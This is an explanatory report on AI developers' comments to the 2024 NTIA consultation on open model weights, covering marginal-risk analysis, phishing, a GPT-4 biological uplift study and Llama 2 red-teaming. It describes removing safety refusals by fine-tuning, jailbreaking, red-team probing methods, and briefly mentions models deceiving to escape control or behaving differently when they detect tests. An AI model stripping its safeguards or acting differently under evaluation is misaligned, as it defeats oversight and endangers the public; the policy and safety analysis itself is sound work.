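# Developer submissions to the 2024 NTIA consultation on widely available model weights

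## What was the 2024 consultation, and who answered it?

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public whether anyone should be free to download the most capable AI models, or whether the companies that build them should keep control of them. NTIA is part of the US Department of Commerce and advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. Several of the largest AI companies replied in writing, including Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. So did Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. In July 2024 NTIA advised the President to monitor models that anyone can download, but not to restrict them for the time being.

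### Weights, downloads and APIs

The consultation concerned model weights, which are the numbers a language model uses in the long series of calculations that turns an input, such as a user's question, into an output. Developers train a model by running it on huge amounts of text while software gradually adjusts the weights until the model responds well. Training is expensive, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. As NTIA (2024) explained when it launched the consultation, a person who has the weights does not need to train the model from scratch.

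Llama 2, released in 2023, is an open-weight model. Meta let people download its weights once they had accepted the licence, and they could then run the model on their own or rented computers, where Meta could not see what they typed. GPT-4, released the same year, is a closed model, however many people use it, because OpenAI kept the weights. Ordinary users reached it through ChatGPT, and programmers through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a model on the provider's machines and receive the answers. OpenAI could therefore log a request, refuse it, or close the customer's account.

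Whoever holds the weights can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, such as text in a language that the original training neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less skill and computing power than building a model. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that ended the consultation, points out that fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, such as a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, and that the altered copy can then be passed on. The developer cannot recall that copy. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point at which anyone could stop the copying. Running a model locally is also attractive because a hospital or a bank can use it without sending its data to the developer.

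Some providers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them through an API, though Meta (2024) told NTIA that working from downloaded weights is cheaper and more flexible and gives people more control over their data. Users also get around closed models' safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking.

Microsoft (2024) described a gradient of release options, from weights, data and code without restrictions on use, through weights alone and then API access, to a model that never leaves the company. It said that a developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor what people do with them, and the user takes on responsibility for the results; with an API, the two share responsibility, but the user depends on the provider to keep the service running. Developers can also move along the gradient through a staged release, widening access step by step while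 watching for harm, as OpenAI did with its early language model GPT-2 in 2019. Under gated access, they let people download weights only after an application or an agreement to terms.

The companies used different terms, so their submissions are harder to compare than they look. Meta called Llama 2 "open source", although its licence prohibits a range of uses. Microsoft urged NTIA to distinguish "open source", which depends on the freedoms a licence grants, from "availability", which concerns who can get the weights. NTIA mostly used "open foundation model". "Open-weight" is narrower and implies nothing about licences, training data or code.

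### The order behind the consultation

NTIA held the consultation under President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), a directive to federal agencies on AI signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to seek public input on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The Commerce Secretary then had to report to the president on the models' benefits and risks and on possible policies. Both the consultation and the report were due within 270 days. President Trump's administration rescinded the order with another, signed on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

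A dual-use foundation model, in the order's definition, has to meet every one of these conditions:

- It learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw material without people labelling each example).
- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, which for this purpose means weights.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

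The order's examples of such tasks are making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and escaping human control by deception. A model stays in the category even if it has safeguards, such as training to refuse these tasks. That provision and the wording about easy modification both fit open weights closely, since a user would modify the model by fine-tuning it.

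The order names no models and sets no test for whether a particular model is dangerous enough to meet the definition. NTIA seems to have applied the term loosely. In its launch announcement, it described dual-use foundation models as powerful models that people can fine-tune and use for multiple purposes, and did not mention danger. In its report, it called Mixtral 8x7B a dual-use foundation model in passing, and gave models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of what falls outside the definition. In practice, NTIA appears to have classified models more by size than by any demonstrated ability to cause harm. The companies wrote largely about the general-purpose models they already had.

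A separate part of the order, section 4.2, required companies to report to the government on powerful models but did not limit the models' release. Companies had to describe their training activities, say who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

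For a sense of scale, a common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or part of one. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23

That is less than a hundredth of the general threshold, so a model could be large enough to meet the definition and still be far below the reporting threshold.

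### Thirty days, nine questions

NTIA started talking to interested groups before it published anything. In *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024), the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, mentions a listening session with non-profits in February. On 21 February NTIA announced a request for comment, the usual way for a federal agency to publish questions and invite anyone to answer in writing. The Federal Register (2024), the government's official gazette, printed it on 26 February with a deadline of 27 March.

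NTIA's request, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), contains nine numbered questions. Seven of them have lettered sub-questions, 39 in total.

| Question | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | What "open" and "widely available" mean, and how long an open model takes to match a closed one |
| 2 | Risks of widely available weights, compared with weights that stay private |
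| 3 | Benefits, compared with fully closed models |
| 4 | Whether the release of other components would change the risks or benefits |
| 5 | Technical safety: evaluations, safeguards, and ways to regain control of weights already in circulation |
| 6 | Legal and business effects, including licences and competition |
| 7 | Voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage the risks, and who should lead |
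| 8 | How to make decisions that will hold up as the technology changes, and whether computing power is a useful threshold |
| 9 | Anything else |

The 30-day comment period was short for that list, and Richards (2024) complained about it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, acknowledged "a tight deadline" at a panel event in March, according to CDO Magazine's *NTIA seeks feedback on risks and benefits of open weight AI models*. The deadline was tight because the President had given NTIA 270 days, which ran out on 26 July. NTIA published its report on 30 July.

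Respondents did not have to answer every question, and the companies organized their comments differently. Hugging Face went through the sub-questions by letter. Meta also followed NTIA's order, at such length that its recommendations begin on page 47. OpenAI ignored the numbering and wrote a short essay about its experience of releasing models, so the absence of a point from its comment is weak evidence of what the company thought about it.

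The number of responses is slightly uncertain. NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments and repeated that number in the July report. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* puts the total at 362. Neither organisation explains the difference. Late or duplicate submissions could explain it, but this is a guess.

The same Open Source Initiative page summarises a selection of the replies, including those from technology companies such as IBM, Intel, Databricks and Stability AI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several trade associations, the Wikimedia Foundation, and researchers from Stanford and Princeton. Most of them favoured open weights, but the selection is not a reliable guide to the overall balance of opinion, because the initiative had its own position to promote and chose comments it found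 compelling. It left out OpenAI's comment and those of two groups that worry about catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stressed that a developer cannot undo a release.

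### Five companies and what they had at stake

**Meta**, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gave away the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use and put an assistant called Meta AI into its own apps. It made most of its money from advertising, so giving the model away cost it few sales. A restriction on releasing weights would have directly interfered with that strategy. Meta told NTIA that openness brings better products and a larger market, that the broad availability of American open models serves the national interest, and that the government should concentrate on common standards for testing.

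**Hugging Face**, with offices in the United States and France, distributed models more than it built them. Hugging Face (2024) described its site as the most widely used platform for sharing machine-learning systems, and limits on downloads would have reduced what it could offer. It also faced a more specific risk, because NTIA named the company in question 7 when it asked whether hosting services should carry models that fail safety standards. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the company's overall position was that open-weight models help competition, innovation and the understanding of AI, and that safety standards should cover both development and deployment.

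**OpenAI** sold access to its flagship models, including GPT-4, through its API and ChatGPT. It had published the weights of some other models, including GPT-2, the image-recognition model CLIP and the speech-recognition model Whisper. Good free models threatened its sales, so it stood to gain from any rule that applied only to open releases, but to lose from one that burdened every advanced developer. OpenAI (2024) concluded that open weights and API access are both useful tools and that the best American AI ecosystem would include both.

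**Microsoft** had commercial interests in both closed and open models. It was OpenAI's main backer and sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service, which had just begun to offer Mistral AI's closed model, Mistral Large. It had also released the weights of its own small Phi models, and it owned GitHub, a code-sharing site that question 7 named alongside Hugging Face. Microsoft concluded that policy should use voluntary frameworks for responsible release to target the specific attributes that create risk, and should avoid treating "open" as a single category.

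**Google** sold access to Gemini, its most capable family of models, but kept the weights. On the day NTIA announced the consultation, Google released Gemma, a family of smaller models whose weights anyone could download under licence terms. In its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), Google described itself as one of a handful of companies that offered both open and closed models, although a rule against open weights would have affected only Gemma. It concluded that openness is a matter of degree, as The Decoder reported in *Google open source AI is a spectrum not a binary choice*, and that governments need to assess both benefits and risks rigorously.

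When the July report appeared, Axios' *Biden admin embraces open source models* (2024) listed start-ups, Meta and IBM as winners and Google and OpenAI as losers. The list roughly reflects who competed with whom, but it oversimplifies the outcome for Google, which gained the freedom to keep releasing Gemma. It also omits Microsoft's own position, which was hedged in both directions.

### What a public comment can prove

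A company's comment is voluntary advocacy made in its own name. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, signed Microsoft's. Commenters are not under oath and face no questions from opponents, and NTIA announced no procedure for checking their claims. It also told them to leave out confidential and proprietary information, because it would generally post the comments online unchanged. This gave the companies a good reason, or a good excuse, to withhold the most useful evidence, such as unpublished safety tests and records of misuse. NTIA still based its findings largely on these comments.

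Some claims in the submissions rest on public research, but others do not. For example, Meta wrote in its introduction that federal departments and agencies were building tools on Llama 2, but did not name any of them there. The submissions also share some sources, so agreement between two of them is not always independent confirmation. Meta and Microsoft both recommended release guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Meta supported its recommendation with a quotation from Joelle Pineau, who was both Meta's vice president for AI research and vice-chair of the partnership's board. Microsoft disclosed in a footnote that it sponsors the partnership.

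Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more trust. OpenAI, which sold closed models, credited open weights with helping academic research and letting people run models on their own devices. Meta, the leading advocate of openness among the large companies, wrote that not every model should be open. It said it had shared the weights of Audiobox, an audio generator, with only a small group of researchers because people could use such tools to impersonate voices. It added that a developer might find that releasing a model made no business sense, with training costs approaching $1 billion for a single model.

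## Against what baseline should the risk of open weights be measured?

The risk of publishing a model's weights depends on the baseline. A model that can explain how a virus spreads looks dangerous compared with having no information, but much less so compared with having a search engine. Meta, Hugging Face and Microsoft all told NTIA to look at marginal risk, which is the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible.

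Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned that idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It came out on 27 February 2024, a day after the Federal Register printed NTIA's questions, and both Meta and Hugging Face cite it. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities and non-profits, but Joelle Pineau worked at Meta and Yacine Jernite at Hugging Face, so both companies were citing work that their own staff had helped to write. The authors said that they did not necessarily speak for their employers.

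### The six steps

The procedure deals with one kind of deliberate misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a government have different resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, such as spam filters or criminal law, and how well they work.
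4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, given the answers to steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

At step 4, the analyst can compare open release either with the world as it is or with one in which the developer offers the same model only through an API. The second comparison requires assessing how well the API's safeguards work.

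Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low when attackers use a model to search software for flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, including fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs until it breaks, and defenders use the same tools to repair flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open-weight models. They also doubted that an API provider could reliably spot such attackers, because an engineer checking her own code sends much the same request. They found a considerable marginal risk, and no easy defence, when people use a model to make fake sexual images of someone without consent. Photoshop made this possible long ago, but users can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and pass it to others who have no skill, and many such models run on a laptop or phone. Nobody can recall the weights in either case,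 so irreversibility alone does not determine how large the marginal risk is.

The authors also scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in all but one, which concerned child sexual abuse material. They stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it does not show on its own that open weights increase the risk. Such a study doesn't show that the risk is small either.

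They acknowledged that the method leaves out accidents and scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. They also noted that it provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether to release a model.

### How the developers applied it

Meta asked NTIA to compare open models both with the technology that existed before them and with closed models. Its example for the first comparison was phishing. For the second, it argued that closed models are not necessarily safer, since thieves can steal weights, insiders can leak them, companies can release them by accident, and users can defeat an API's safeguards. All of these can happen, but Meta did not estimate how often they do, and weights that might leak pose less risk than weights that are already public. Meta also conceded that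 safety problems can be harder to fix in an open model, because the developer cannot patch copies that other people hold.

Hugging Face was more precise. It first gave conditions under which any model, open or closed, makes matters worse: the model creates a new kind of attack or lowers the cost of an existing one, and the attackers could not have built a model of their own for the purpose. It then gave three further conditions under which open weights can be riskier than an API:

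- The attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the API does not offer.
- Software can easily recognise the malicious content as malicious.
- The API's safeguards withstand basic attempts to get around them.

The last two items in the list of dangers describe when an API gives real protection. If the provider cannot tell a criminal's request from an ordinary one, keeping the weights private adds little protection.

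Hugging Face's wording suggests that all three conditions must hold together, which is too strict. If a filter on the API reliably blocks a request that the model itself would answer, the open version is more dangerous even if nobody fine-tunes it. The list also omits cases where a provider recognises the customer but not the content. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the groups had run the models on their own hardware.

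OpenAI proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess the potential for catastrophic harm in the same way whether they plan to publish the weights or sell access. It did not make comparison with other models its main test. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, sorted models into four levels of risk, and OpenAI promised not to deploy a model at either of the top two levels unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". For an open release, it said testers should also try the changes that a malicious user could feasibly make, including fine-tuning, and developers should take into account that users can often remove safeguards built around the model.

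The same assessment, applied to every developer, could still produce different outcomes. A company could use filters and monitoring to bring a high-risk model down to "Medium" on its API, but it would lose those tools once it published the weights. OpenAI acknowledged this difference but said the consequences were limited at the time, because it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky.

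### NTIA's three conditions

NTIA adopted marginal risk as the basis of its report and wrote that commenters generally agreed with it. A footnote in the report's *Background* chapter supports this by quoting 17 of the 332 comments. One of the 17 is from Bommasani and colleagues, and others are from organisations whose staff had co-written their paper, such as Meta, GitHub and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The approach was clearly popular, but this overlap makes the footnote weaker evidence of independent agreement than 17 quotations would suggest.

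For NTIA, a risk is marginal only if it meets all of these conditions, and the same goes for a benefit:

1. It differs in size between dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and such models without them. A risk that open and closed models create equally does not count.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for non-AI technology and for AI models outside the legal definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A risk that search engines create equally does not count.
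3. It comes from models that will have widely available weights in the future, over and above those whose weights are already public.

The third condition goes beyond the two comparisons Meta had proposed. NTIA reasoned that a restriction works best on models that are not yet public, so policymakers should ask whether those models would add substantially to what people can already download. It noted that the condition matters most for policies that restrict the weights themselves, and that other policies need not meet it.

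Together, the conditions set a new open model against the most dangerous of the alternatives. Written as a formula, which NTIA did not do:

marginal risk = R(new open model) − max[R(closed models), R(other technology), R(open models already public)]

R stands for the amount of harm that each makes possible. If any term in the square brackets is as large as the first term, the marginal risk is zero, however large the harm is.

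NTIA warned that measuring marginal risk does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist, and wrote that the risks of open and closed models both need managing. This warning is consistent with the third condition only if marginal risk is used to help decide whether open weights deserve stricter rules than other things that are just as dangerous, not whether the total danger is tolerable. If an open model and a closed model could both help someone start an epidemic, the marginal risk of the open one might be zero, and the sensible response might be to restrict both.

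On a strict reading of the second condition in NTIA's test, sexual images made without consent and child abuse material are not a marginal harm if a small model can make them as well as a large one can. Yet a comment from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), written by some of the researchers who developed the framework, singled out both as likely marginal risks. Hugging Face thought that such images were the most pressing problem, and observed that the most concerning models fall well below the proposed size thresholds. NTIA admitted that parameter count may not correspond to performance and called the exclusion of smaller models a limitation of its report.

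### Phishing, step by step

In a phishing attack, a criminal sends a deceptive message to get a password, a payment or access to a computer network. The threat (step 1) is that someone with little skill uses a language model to write personalised emails to many people. Phishing was common long before language models (step 2). Email services and operating systems filter messages whether a person or a machine wrote them (step 3).

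The problems begin at step 4. Kapoor and colleagues scored seven studies, including a 2023 paper by Julian Hazell on using language models for targeted phishing. They found that Hazell described the threat clearly but did not analyse how open models would get past existing filters or examine his own assumptions, such as whether criminals could already write messages cheaply without AI.

Meta argued that language models do not necessarily increase the risk from phishing. They could produce sophisticated phishing emails at scale, but criminals do not need a model to write one, and the harm arises only when a recipient acts on it. Meta wanted defences at the receiving end, such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It added that language models are good at detecting phishing, which addresses step 5.

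NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter, by contrast, suggests that the most significant possible cyber risk in the near term may be that open weights aid phishing and other social engineering (tricking people instead of breaking into machines).

A simple breakdown shows where they differ:

losses = messages sent × share that get through × share of recipients who are fooled × average loss

Meta's case rests on the second and fourth terms. Filters stop the message, or a second proof of identity makes the stolen password useless, whoever wrote the text. But a language model could raise the first term by making messages easier to write and the third by making them more convincing. Meta therefore has to assume either that writing was never what held criminals back or that the defences will cope with the increase. NTIA seems to assume that time and writing skill do limit phishing. It worried that attacks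 might grow in scale until law enforcement could not keep up.

The two statements conflict less than they appear to. Meta said "not necessarily", and NTIA ranked phishing above other cyber risks without calling the phishing risk large. NTIA also called the marginal cyber risk of open weights unclear overall and noted that hackers may not bother to change methods that already work.

Neither of them resolved the comparison between open and closed models, but Hugging Face's conditions help with it. A good phishing email looks like an ordinary business email, so an API provider will often fail to recognise a request for one. Language models could therefore make phishing much worse without open weights adding much to the harm, because criminals could use a closed model almost as easily. Open weights would mainly help criminals whose accounts a provider could identify and close.

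Later researchers have tried to quantify part of the problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a phishing scenario that compares a baseline in which attackers get no significant help from AI with an estimate in which all of them use it fully. This comparison is relevant to the dispute over existing technology, but it estimates the effect of AI as a whole, not of open weights.

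### What happens when the baseline rises

Each open release changes the baseline for the next one. If a regulator judges each model only against its predecessor and accepts any increase in risk below a fixed threshold, the total increase after n releases can be almost n times that threshold, even though every model passed. For example, twenty hypothetical releases that each raise the yearly chance of some disaster by 0.1 percentage points raise it by 2 points altogether.

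This has become the main criticism of the method. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open release only against earlier open releases. It adds that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model but not an open one, so a developer that justifies an open release by pointing to an equally capable closed model may be making a temporary risk permanent. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed until the total is unacceptable.

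Competition speeds this up. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies that count the risk they expect from competitors may all behave recklessly, each because it expects the others to. It still favors marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens but did not create, such as cyberattacks, provided that the increase is stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

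One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. NTIA's third condition uses a post-AI baseline. A fixed baseline would expose the accumulated increase in risk, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a developer that holds to an old standard may fall behind others with weaker safeguards. NTIA's approach also has a good practical argument in its favor, because blocking a model that is no more dangerous than one people can already download prevents very little harm.

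That argument is sound for a single release, but it treats the baseline as given, even though earlier release decisions produced it. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Withers (2024) argued that the effect of any one release fades as developers publish more capable weights, and that policy influences how quickly they do so.

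OpenAI later relied on the rising baseline. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, calls that comparison a "moving target" and notes that OpenAI made it without external oversight. Companies still use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that these include human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model and its competitors' models.

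### Who has to prove what

The evidence for step 4 also tends to come late. As NTIA acknowledged, researchers mostly study models that are already public, so their results are of relatively little use in judging the next release, and proof that would justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model is out. NTIA proposed to watch for "leading indicators", especially the abilities of the best closed models, because it thought open models were likely to match them within months or years. This is a reasonable partial answer, since it gives warning of what an open model will be able to do, though not of what people will add to it by fine-tuning.

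MIRI (2024) told NTIA that there was no rigorous way to evaluate the costs and benefits of releasing weights, because nobody could establish the limits of a model's abilities. After release, users might find new prompting or fine-tuning techniques that made a seemingly harmless model dangerous. Models might also behave differently if they detected a test. MIRI therefore wanted developers to release weights only when confident that doing so would not cause significant harm. It thought the models of 2024 probably did not pose catastrophic risks, and it accepted that open access helps safety researchers.

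MIRI was mainly concerned with losing control of future AI systems, a risk that Kapoor and colleagues had left out. Marginal risk is a poor measure of that danger. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which estimates the harm that would occur without language models and then how much they add, notes that loss of control has no such baseline. If only advanced AI can cause the harm, comparing it with older technology does not lower the estimated risk.

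Withers objected on more conventional security grounds. Open weights give a head start to people who could not or would not pay to train such a model, and governments may have private data, such as data on hacking, that they can use to fine-tune it. The marginal risk therefore depends on who downloads the model, and a test that uses only public data could miss what a hostile intelligence service would be able to do with the model.

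Defenders of openness answered some of these concerns. Stanford HAI argued that misuse may be best stopped downstream of the weights, where hardening the targets protects people from open and closed models alike, and it asked the government to fund better risk assessment. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told NTIA that even a wholly new risk does not necessarily call for restrictions, citing the car, which made some crimes easier. The comparison works for harms society can absorb and learn from, as it did with getaway cars, but not for a catastrophe on the scale MIRI had in mind.

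Much of the disagreement is about what to do when the evidence for step 4 of Kapoor and colleagues' framework, marginal risk, is inconclusive. GitHub told NTIA that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions, which puts the burden of proof on those who want them. MIRI put it on the developer. The framework cannot settle this, because it shows where evidence is missing but not who should have the burden of proof.

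Two proposals from 2026 shift some of the burden to developers. *Beyond the Binary* recommends tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* keeps marginal risk but treats the comparison at release as insufficient. It cites the Chinese open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to argue that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get around the safeguards, and that later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. It also reports that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as MIRI had feared, and that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. It proposes defining in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation after release. Such an evaluation can alert defenders and inform the decision about the next model, but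 the weights already released will still be in circulation.

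## What evidence did developers give on weapons, hacking and sexual imagery?

OpenAI cited an experiment on whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack. Meta described how hundreds of testers had probed Llama 2, and recommended a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that its researchers had built to see whether models help hackers. Hugging Face reported no experiment of its own, but argued that the most pressing harm came from fake sexual images, which people were already making with models far too small to meet the legal definition.

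### GPT-4 and biological threats

OpenAI wrote in its comment that a recent study of GPT-4's ability to help create biological threats had "concluded that it poses no significant marginal risk". The study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was more tentative. It reported "at most a mild uplift", or improvement, over what people could do without the model, and called the result inconclusive.

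OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned about 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and the rest to use the internet plus GPT-4. The students used the ordinary GPT-4, which refuses some dangerous requests, while the biologists used a research version that answered them directly.

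Each participant worked alone on five tasks, which covered devising an attack, acquiring the agent, growing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Biosecurity specialists at the company Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and based each one on a different agent so that nobody would learn a complete recipe. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. Accuracy measured whether an answer included every key step, and completeness measured whether it included the practical details needed to carry out those steps.

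| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. GPT-4 also did not make participants faster, and their answers showed little originality with or without it.

The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, however. OpenAI acknowledged that 100 participants gave it enough statistical power to detect only very large effects. A rough calculation shows how large. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a one-sided test will detect 80% of the time is approximately:

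d ≈ (z + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Here d is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, and z depends on what chance of a false alarm the researchers accept. At 5%, z is 1.64, and with 25 people per group d is about 0.7. OpenAI was stricter because it ran many tests, and some would have looked significant by luck. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. If it counted all 50 combinations of five measures, five tasks and two groups, z rises to 3.09 and d to about 1.1. GPT-4 would then have had to lift the average user above roughly 86% of the internet-only group for the researchers to detect the effect reliably.

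OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without correcting for multiple comparisons. On almost every question, more of the people with GPT-4 scored at least 8, OpenAI's threshold for concern, although these differences were not significant either. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 brought students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. OpenAI warned that ordinary significance tests are designed to limit false alarms, whereas the more serious mistake here may be to miss a real danger.

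OpenAI's comment to NTIA left all of this out. The study had found only that its differences were not statistically significant, but "no significant marginal risk" sounds like a finding that the risk is small. Nine days before OpenAI submitted the comment, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that even "at most a mild uplift" might overstate what the study had shown.

Some features of the design probably made GPT-4 look less useful than it could be. Participants had at most five hours, they could not use the model's browsing or data-analysis tools, and students with GPT-4 spent some of that time trying to get around its safeguards. On the other hand, participants only had to write plans, not make anything. Step-by-step methods for dangerous agents were easier to find online than OpenAI had expected, and it suspected that the real obstacles were laboratory access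 and expertise. If so, even a large improvement in written plans might lead to few additional attacks.

### What GPT-4 can show about open-weight models

OpenAI tested GPT-4, whose weights are not public. Open models in early 2024 were generally less capable, so if GPT-4 gave little help even to experts whose version never refused, an open model with its refusals removed would probably not have given more. The study therefore sets a rough upper limit on the danger from open models of that time, although its low statistical power makes that limit uncertain.

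The ceiling applied only until open models overtook GPT-4, as they since have, and it did not cover models that users had trained further on specialist data. OpenAI's comment recommended testing modified versions of models for open releases and cited the study as an example, but the model in the study had been modified to remove refusals, not to add knowledge of biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave NTIA an example of someone adding such knowledge. Less than a month after the release of Evo, an open-weight model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

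The study also could not show how much protection refusals provide. All the experts with GPT-4 had the unrestricted version and all the students had the ordinary one, so comparing them would mix the effect of refusals with the effect of expertise. OpenAI fixed this in a later experiment, described in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, its newer model GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. The difference in results between the two GPT-4o groups is a better guide to what an open release adds, because it estimates how much a dangerous user gains without refusals.

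NTIA reached a stronger conclusion than this evidence supported. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. The footnote to that sentence gives a possible counterexample, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and cites no supporting study. On the same page, NTIA said it was unclear how the information from open models compared with what people could get from closed models and search engines.

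The footnotes around that passage repeatedly cite a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, rather than OpenAI's. RAND had 45 participants plan biological attacks in groups, which it randomly assigned to use the internet either with or without a language model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reports that RAND found no statistically significant uplift from the model. Walsh thought RAND had also overstated its result by announcing that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, when it had tested only planning. The same review lists an earlier classroom exercise, from 2023, that suggested there was uplift, but it involved about a dozen undergraduates and had no internet-only group for comparison. NTIA could fairly have made the weaker claim that nobody had demonstrated a significant uplift.

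### Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2

Meta told NTIA that more than 350 people had red-teamed Llama 2. They were employees, contractors and outside suppliers, and some were specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They asked the model about subjects including human trafficking, drugs and planning crimes, and tried to confuse it with hypothetical questions, misspellings and long conversations. Meta also submitted Llama 2 to a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacking convention, where more than 2,500 hackers tested models from several companies.

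Meta's comment describes who took part and what they tried, but not how often they succeeded. *Llama 2* (2023), the research paper that accompanied the model, gives some of this information. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the number of prompts that drew a response that broke Meta's rules fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour over successive rounds of testing and retraining.

It is weak evidence about open release, though, because it measures whether the model refuses, not what it can do. In one example from the paper, a user asks for a scam email requesting $10,000. An early version of the model wrote the email, and a later one declined. Someone with the weights can often undo the safety training by fine-tuning, so the earlier version's behaviour is at least as relevant to misuse. Meta's researchers also advised developers to add safeguards before deploying the base version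 of Llama 2, which had not gone through this training. The paper gives scores for that version on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and social bias, but these tests have little to do with weapons.

Meta said it had specifically tested whether Llama 2 could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its comment referred NTIA to the Llama 2 paper but did not explain how the tests worked, what they compared the model with or what they found. Meta also said it had engaged outside experts to help test future large models, with an emphasis on chemical and biological risks.

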